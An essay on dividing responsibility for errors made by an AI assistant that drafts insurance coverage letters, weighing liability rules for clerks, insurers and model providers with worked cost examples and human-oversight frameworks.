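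The studies used imagined cases, all set in banking, and the researchers did not preregister them. Putting more responsibility on the human isn't necessarily a mistake, since an AI system can't apologise or lose its job. The studies concern how people divide responsibility within the team, so they don't show how much people would assign to the bank that set up the team.

The clerk has more control than the Therac-25 technicians did, because he can compare the answer with the policy. How much more control he has depends on his workload and his screen, both of which the insurer sets. The same applies to a nurse whose job is to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that when the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, people blame the nurse for missing the mistake instead of blaming the chatbot.

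Relying on such a person can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Yet the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause. Green proposes that agencies instead be required to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool.

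### What professionals agree to

Some people accept a duty to verify as part of their paid work. A client pays a lawyer partly for the time it takes to check that the cases in a brief exist, and the lawyer can usually refuse work if the deadline is too short to do it properly. A lawyer who files citations invented by an AI system has failed to do something the client paid for, and it makes little difference that the software was persuasive.

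This reply is good where the professional has that control. It is weaker for a hospital doctor who can't choose the software or the length of an appointment, and weaker still for the clerk, whose employer decides how many letters he must finish. Even a professional's duty must be one that people can perform, and a radiologist may have no independent way to check an AI system's reading of a faint shadow.

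The professional may not be the only one responsible for an error. A law firm that gives its staff an unreliable tool and an impossible deadline has also made a mistake.

### Holding the organisation to reasonable measures

If an organisation can't control how people interpret an AI system's answers, it seems fair to judge it on what it can control. Under this standard, an insurer that tested its assistant, trained its clerks and gave them time to check its answers would owe nothing for a mistake that happened anyway. The standard gives careful organisations an advantage over careless ones and lets them deploy a useful system without risking financial ruin over one clerk's error.

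The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. Outsiders can see a policy document, a completed course or a disclaimer more easily than they can see whether clerks catch errors. Yet the evidence that any of these measures prevents mistakes is mixed at best. An insurer may therefore spend its money on measures that are easy to document, even if other, possibly cheaper, ones would prevent more mistakes.

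Such a standard can discourage an organisation from finding out how well its measures work. If the insurer discovers that its clerks miss 70% of errors, it will struggle to argue that relying on them was reasonable, whereas it can truthfully say it didn't know if it never measures. A court or regulator could remove this advantage by treating the failure to measure as unreasonable in itself.

### Holding the organisation to the outcome

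The insurer can control how many mistakes it makes without controlling each clerk's decision. This weakens the objection that it's unfair to make the insurer pay for every wrong letter when it can't make a clerk read the exclusions. Suppose its assistant drafts 10,000 letters, 2% of them are wrong and the clerks catch 30% of the errors. The insurer can't know which mistakes will get through, but it can expect about 140. If the mistakes are independent, the number will nearly always fall between about 117 and 163.

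The insurer also chose to deploy the assistant, keeps the savings and can change the model, the screen or the workload. It can buy liability insurance or spread the cost over all its policies, whereas a customer with a flooded basement can do neither. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly argues for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) in the case of AI agents, so that a firm can't avoid responsibility by pointing to an agent's apparent autonomy.

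That paper would place responsibility on the humans who configure the system. If this meant the junior engineer who entered the settings, it would create another moral crumple zone. Responsibility has to extend to whoever decided to use the system on those terms and could have paid for better ones.

### Who would pay for a better check

If each of the 140 wrong letters causes £5,000 of loss, whoever bears it, the total is £700,000. For £100,000, the insurer can buy an automatic check that compares each draft with the customer's policy and stops half of the wrong ones. The clerks then see 100 wrong letters instead of 200 and still catch 30%, so 70 go out. The check prevents £350,000 of loss, so it is worth buying for everyone taken together. The table shows whether the insurer would buy it.

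| Who answers for the loss | Insurer's cost without the check | Insurer's cost with the check | Does the insurer buy it? | Loss left with clerks and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | £0 | £100,000 | No | £700,000 |
| The insurer, unless it took reasonable measures (training is enough) | £0 | £100,000 | No | £700,000 |
| The insurer, unless it took reasonable measures (these include the check) | At least £350,000 | £100,000 | Yes | £350,000 |
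| The insurer, whatever measures it took | £700,000 | £450,000 | Yes | £0 |

If 20 clerks had to cover the whole loss, each would owe £35,000, or nearly 1,460 hours' pay at £24 an hour. Each would willingly contribute £5,000 to the check, since it would save them £17,500, but only the insurer can install it. In practice the clerks couldn't pay what they owed, and most of the loss would stay with the customers.

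A standard of reasonable measures works well if the court asks whether the check costs less than the loss it prevents. But to answer that, the court needs to know how often the assistant is wrong, how many of its errors the clerks catch and how well the check works. The insurer is best placed to find this out, but it may prefer not to.

If the insurer is responsible for the outcome, nobody else has to work out which measures are reasonable. The insurer will buy any check that costs less than the loss it prevents, and will choose a cheaper method if it finds one. For example, it could also reduce the number of wrong letters to 70 by raising the clerks' catch rate from 30% to 65%. If showing the exclusions on the screen achieved this for £60,000, the insurer would choose that method instead.

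The table leaves out the insurer's reputation, which gives it some reason to prevent mistakes under any rule. Liability insurance can weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent them. If the premium it pays is the same whether 70 or 140 wrong letters go out, the insurer saves little by buying the check. To preserve that incentive, the premium has to reflect the measured number of mistakes.

### Useful systems that nobody offers

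Holding organisations fully responsible for outcomes can also lead them to withhold systems that do more good than harm. Suppose a hospital offers a free chatbot to 10,000 patients. It helps 9,900 of them by an average of £50 each and harms the other 100 by an average of £3,000 each. The benefits total £495,000 and the harm £300,000. But the hospital would pay for all the harm and collect none of the benefits, so it would have a strong reason to switch the chatbot off.

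This objection is weaker for the insurer, which keeps the money that the assistant saves on wages. For a free public service, a government could pay some of the compensation itself, or limit the hospital's liability if the hospital publishes its error rates. Leaving patients to bear the loss would also keep the chatbot running, but the 100 people it harms would go uncompensated so that the rest could benefit.

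An organisation may also withhold a useful system if it is held responsible for mistakes made with AI but not for others. Suppose the assistant saves £300,000 in wages. With the automatic check, it costs £100,000 and leads to £350,000 of losses, so the net cost is £150,000. Clerks working without it would make 40 mistakes, which cost £200,000. The assistant is the better choice by £50,000, but an insurer that paid only for mistakes made with AI would go back to working by hand. The same rule should therefore apply to letters handled with and without AI.

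The reasonable-measures standard has the opposite weakness. If clerks working by hand made no mistakes, the assistant would leave the insurer and its customers £150,000 worse off overall. The insurer would still deploy it, because it would gain £200,000 after paying for the check, while its customers would bear the £350,000 loss.

Compensation can make customers less careful too, since they have less to lose from a wrong answer. An insurer shouldn't have to pay a customer who knew the answer was wrong and hired the contractor anyway. But it is much harder to justify expecting customers to find a mistake that the insurer's own clerks missed.

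### Matching accountability to control

Control over an AI system is usually spread among several parties, but these positions assume that one party answers for everything. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston offer a theory of how to divide accountability among the people who develop and use such systems. People have control if they understand what is happening, can predict what comes next and can influence it. They are accountable if they have to explain their conduct to, for example, an employer or a court, and may face consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so, so Grote and colleagues argue that whoever has one should also have the other.

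Accountability and control don't always belong to the same person. A clerk may have to answer for mistakes he can't prevent, or a manager may control the workload without answering for the results. These situations often occur together, because someone with control can pass the accountability to someone without it. An insurer does this if it halves the time clerks have to check each letter and then disciplines them for missing errors.

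Who should answer depends on how far a system adapts by itself and how well people can understand it.

| Type of system | Who has control | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for users to understand and correct | Users control the results; developers control how the system works | Users for the results; developers for a working system that users can control |
| Too complex for users, but developers can limit or freeze it | Mostly developers | Developers, including for the results |
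| Too complex even for developers to predict | Developers have limited control through testing, monitoring and restrictions | Developers; senior management if it pushes them beyond what they can control |

The insurance assistant doesn't fit neatly into one row. The clerk can't understand or predict the language model, but he can often check its answer against the policy. He has real control when the question is about a clause on his screen, but almost none when the answer depends on an amendment he can't open. A sensible division of responsibility would therefore vary with the question, even for the same clerk and model.

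Some evidence supports the basic idea. Grote and colleagues cite research in which accountability caused less stress for people with more freedom in their jobs, and a review that found accountability reduces biases only if people understand those biases and their effects. The theory as a whole has not yet been tested directly.

Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate the division of responsibility throughout the life of a system, sharing information and looking for joint gains. For example, a developer might agree to make a model more predictable because fewer mistakes would mean fewer legal claims. But a claims clerk has little to bargain with, and neither does a small insurer that buys a standard product from a large AI company. The party with the most power may keep control and pass on accountability. Grote and colleagues recognise this danger, but their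 solution depends on the parties being willing to cooperate.

### What an overseer needs

An insurer also has to organise how people check AI output, which a theory of responsibility doesn't explain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this. It defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough.

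The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides the oversight into three layers. In the insurer's case, the clerk corrects individual answers before they go out. A technical team looks at many answers together and can change the model or the workflow. A compliance officer checks that the insurer meets its legal and contractual duties. One person can have more than one role, as the clerk does when he both uses the assistant and oversees its answers.

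Each layer needs certain conditions. The table applies them to the clerk.

| Condition | In the clerk's case | Who mainly provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | He can open the customer's current policy and the description of the damage | Insurer |
| He can notice what matters | The exclusions are easy to see, and he has time to look | Insurer |
| He can interpret it | He knows that the policy treats water from a drain differently | Clerk, with training |
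| He is able to act | He may hold back the letter, and is willing to | Insurer and clerk |
| Acting is practical | A specialist can take the question the same day | Insurer |

The insurer provides most of these conditions, so a clerk who misses an error hasn't necessarily failed at his job. Gaube and colleagues warn that when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, their oversight creates only an illusion of control, and they can become scapegoats.

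Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that having two overseers could make it unclear who was responsible, so the roles needed to be better defined. These exercises show that the template can uncover gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it make fewer mistakes. The framework also leaves open what to do when effective oversight isn't possible.

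### The provider's share

The insurer can change which model it uses, but usually not how the model works. Suppose the provider updates the model without notice and the error rate rises from 2% to 3%. The clerks still catch 30% of errors, so 210 wrong letters go out instead of 140, which costs an extra £350,000. The provider would be at fault, because it could have tested the update and warned the insurer. If the errors increased because the insurer had connected the assistant to last year's policies, the insurer would be at fault instead.

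The customer shouldn't have to find out which of these happened. It is simpler for the insurer to compensate the customer and then recover the provider's share under its contract with the provider. This works only if the contract allows it, and *Unsafe at any AUC* describes providers disclaiming responsibility for downstream harms. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small insurer may have to either accept the disclaimer or do without the model.

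Many experts would give providers a large share of the responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate who was responsible for addressing 24 AI risks and who was vulnerable to them. For nearly all the risks, the experts considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and affected people the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

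The case for holding the provider responsible is strongest when a fault affects every customer of the same model, because fixing it once protects them all. But the 24 risks include cyberattacks and weapons, which have little in common with a mistake in a letter about a drain. That mistake also depended on the insurer's own policy wording, data and screen, which the provider may never have seen.

### The person who never sees the output

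The customer with the flooded basement saw only the clerk's letter. Grote and colleagues say they consider such people "indirectly", because they assume that a good division of responsibility between developers and users will also protect those affected. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a similar criticism of research on human oversight, which usually focuses on whether a judge or doctor uses AI well. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it.

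Compensation protects people only if they discover the mistake. Suppose the insurer wrongly confirms cover in half of the 140 mistaken letters and wrongly refuses it in the other half. All of the first group complain once the insurer rejects their claims, but only one in ten of the second group do. The insurer then pays for 77 mistakes instead of 140, or £385,000 instead of £700,000. The automatic check would save it about £192,500, so it would buy the check at £100,000 but not at £200,000, even though the check would prevent £350,000 of loss.

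Holding the insurer responsible for the outcome isn't enough for people who don't know that they have lost anything. A refusal letter should quote the clause behind the decision, so that the customer can check it, and explain how to have someone else review the decision. Telling customers that the insurer used AI may help them ask better questions, but it isn't a substitute for quoting the clause. The insurer should also check a sample of refusals itself and write to the customers it wrongly turned away.

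### Counting human checks only at a measured rate

An insurer that assumes its clerks catch 90% of errors expects 20 wrong letters, at a cost of £100,000. The automatic check would appear to save only £50,000, so the insurer would turn it down. At the true rate of 30%, the check saves £350,000. If *r* is the share of errors that clerks catch, the loss the check prevents is

½ × 200 × (1 − *r*) × £5,000 = £500,000 × (1 − *r*)

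This exceeds the £100,000 cost unless clerks catch more than 80% of errors. An insurer should therefore measure how many errors its clerks catch, for example by planting some, before counting them as a safeguard. Green's demand for evidence before adoption follows the same reasoning.

The objection is that no organisation has measured the rate at which its staff catch errors from a system it hasn't used yet, and counting human checks as worthless until it has would block useful systems. A trial on past cases could supply a first estimate without putting customers at risk. The rate may also change after launch. If clerks came to trust the automatic check and caught only 10% of the errors it missed, 90 wrong letters would go out instead of the expected 70. The automatic check would still be worth buying, but the insurer would have to measure again to know how much it had gained.

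### Giving people the means to do what they must

The insurer should hold the clerk to a duty only if he has the time, information and authority to carry it out. This follows from both Grote's theory and the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set out. Time is often the first of these to be missing. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

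Careless employees could use this as an excuse, since almost anyone can claim to have been too busy. The insurer can reduce disputes over such claims by deciding in advance how many minutes a coverage letter should take and letting clerks report at the time that they are falling behind. The excuse would then be weak for a clerk who had 20 minutes and the policy open and reported no problem, but strong for one who had warned twice that he couldn't finish the checks.

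If the clerk is allowed to hold back a letter but loses his bonus whenever he does, he will rarely use that authority. Grote and colleagues recommend that organisations make sure nobody is punished for overriding an AI system's recommendation. An insurer can still correct a clerk who repeatedly overrides good answers, but it should do this by showing him the right clause.

### Preferring duties that an outsider can verify

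The insurer should require the clerk to attach the exclusion they relied on, because a customer, an auditor or a court can compare that clause with the letter. A duty to consider the assistant's answer carefully is worse, because nobody can later establish whether the clerk did so. For the same reason, the insurer should keep its own record of which documents the assistant retrieved. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that regulators should rely on records that the surrounding software captures as events happen, because an AI agent's later explanation of itself may not be true.

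Duties that are easy to verify can crowd out more important ones, and a clerk can attach a clause without reading it. If an outside specialist also reviewed a random sample of letters each quarter and published the share that were wrong, the insurer would find it harder to present good paperwork as evidence of good performance.

Professionals should still have duties that are hard to verify, such as weighing evidence carefully, but an organisation shouldn't rely on such a duty as its only protection against a serious mistake.

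### Changing or withholding answers that people can't check

If people can't realistically check an answer, adding a person to approve it mainly provides someone to blame. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme changed its focus after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve a similar problem, that of having a driver take over in unexpected situations. Grote and colleagues give a less drastic example, in which developers restrict a face recognition system to photographs taken in good light because they trained it on such photographs.

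If the assistant can't read a customer's amendments, the insurer could similarly have it show the relevant clauses without saying whether the loss is covered, or pass the question to a specialist who can see the whole file. Either way, no one would have to resist a coverage answer that ignores the amendments.

The strongest argument against withholding answers is that the alternative may be no better. Elish notes that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer, even though they create new kinds of accident. The insurer should therefore compare the assistant with whoever would replace it, rather than with a perfect expert. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 6% of 1,000 questions about amendments, the clerks can't catch any of these errors, and specialists would charge £20 per question. If the specialists are wrong on 4%, spending £20,000 on them prevents 20 mistakes that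 would have cost £100,000 in total. If they are also wrong on 6%, the insurer spends £20,000 without making its customers any safer.
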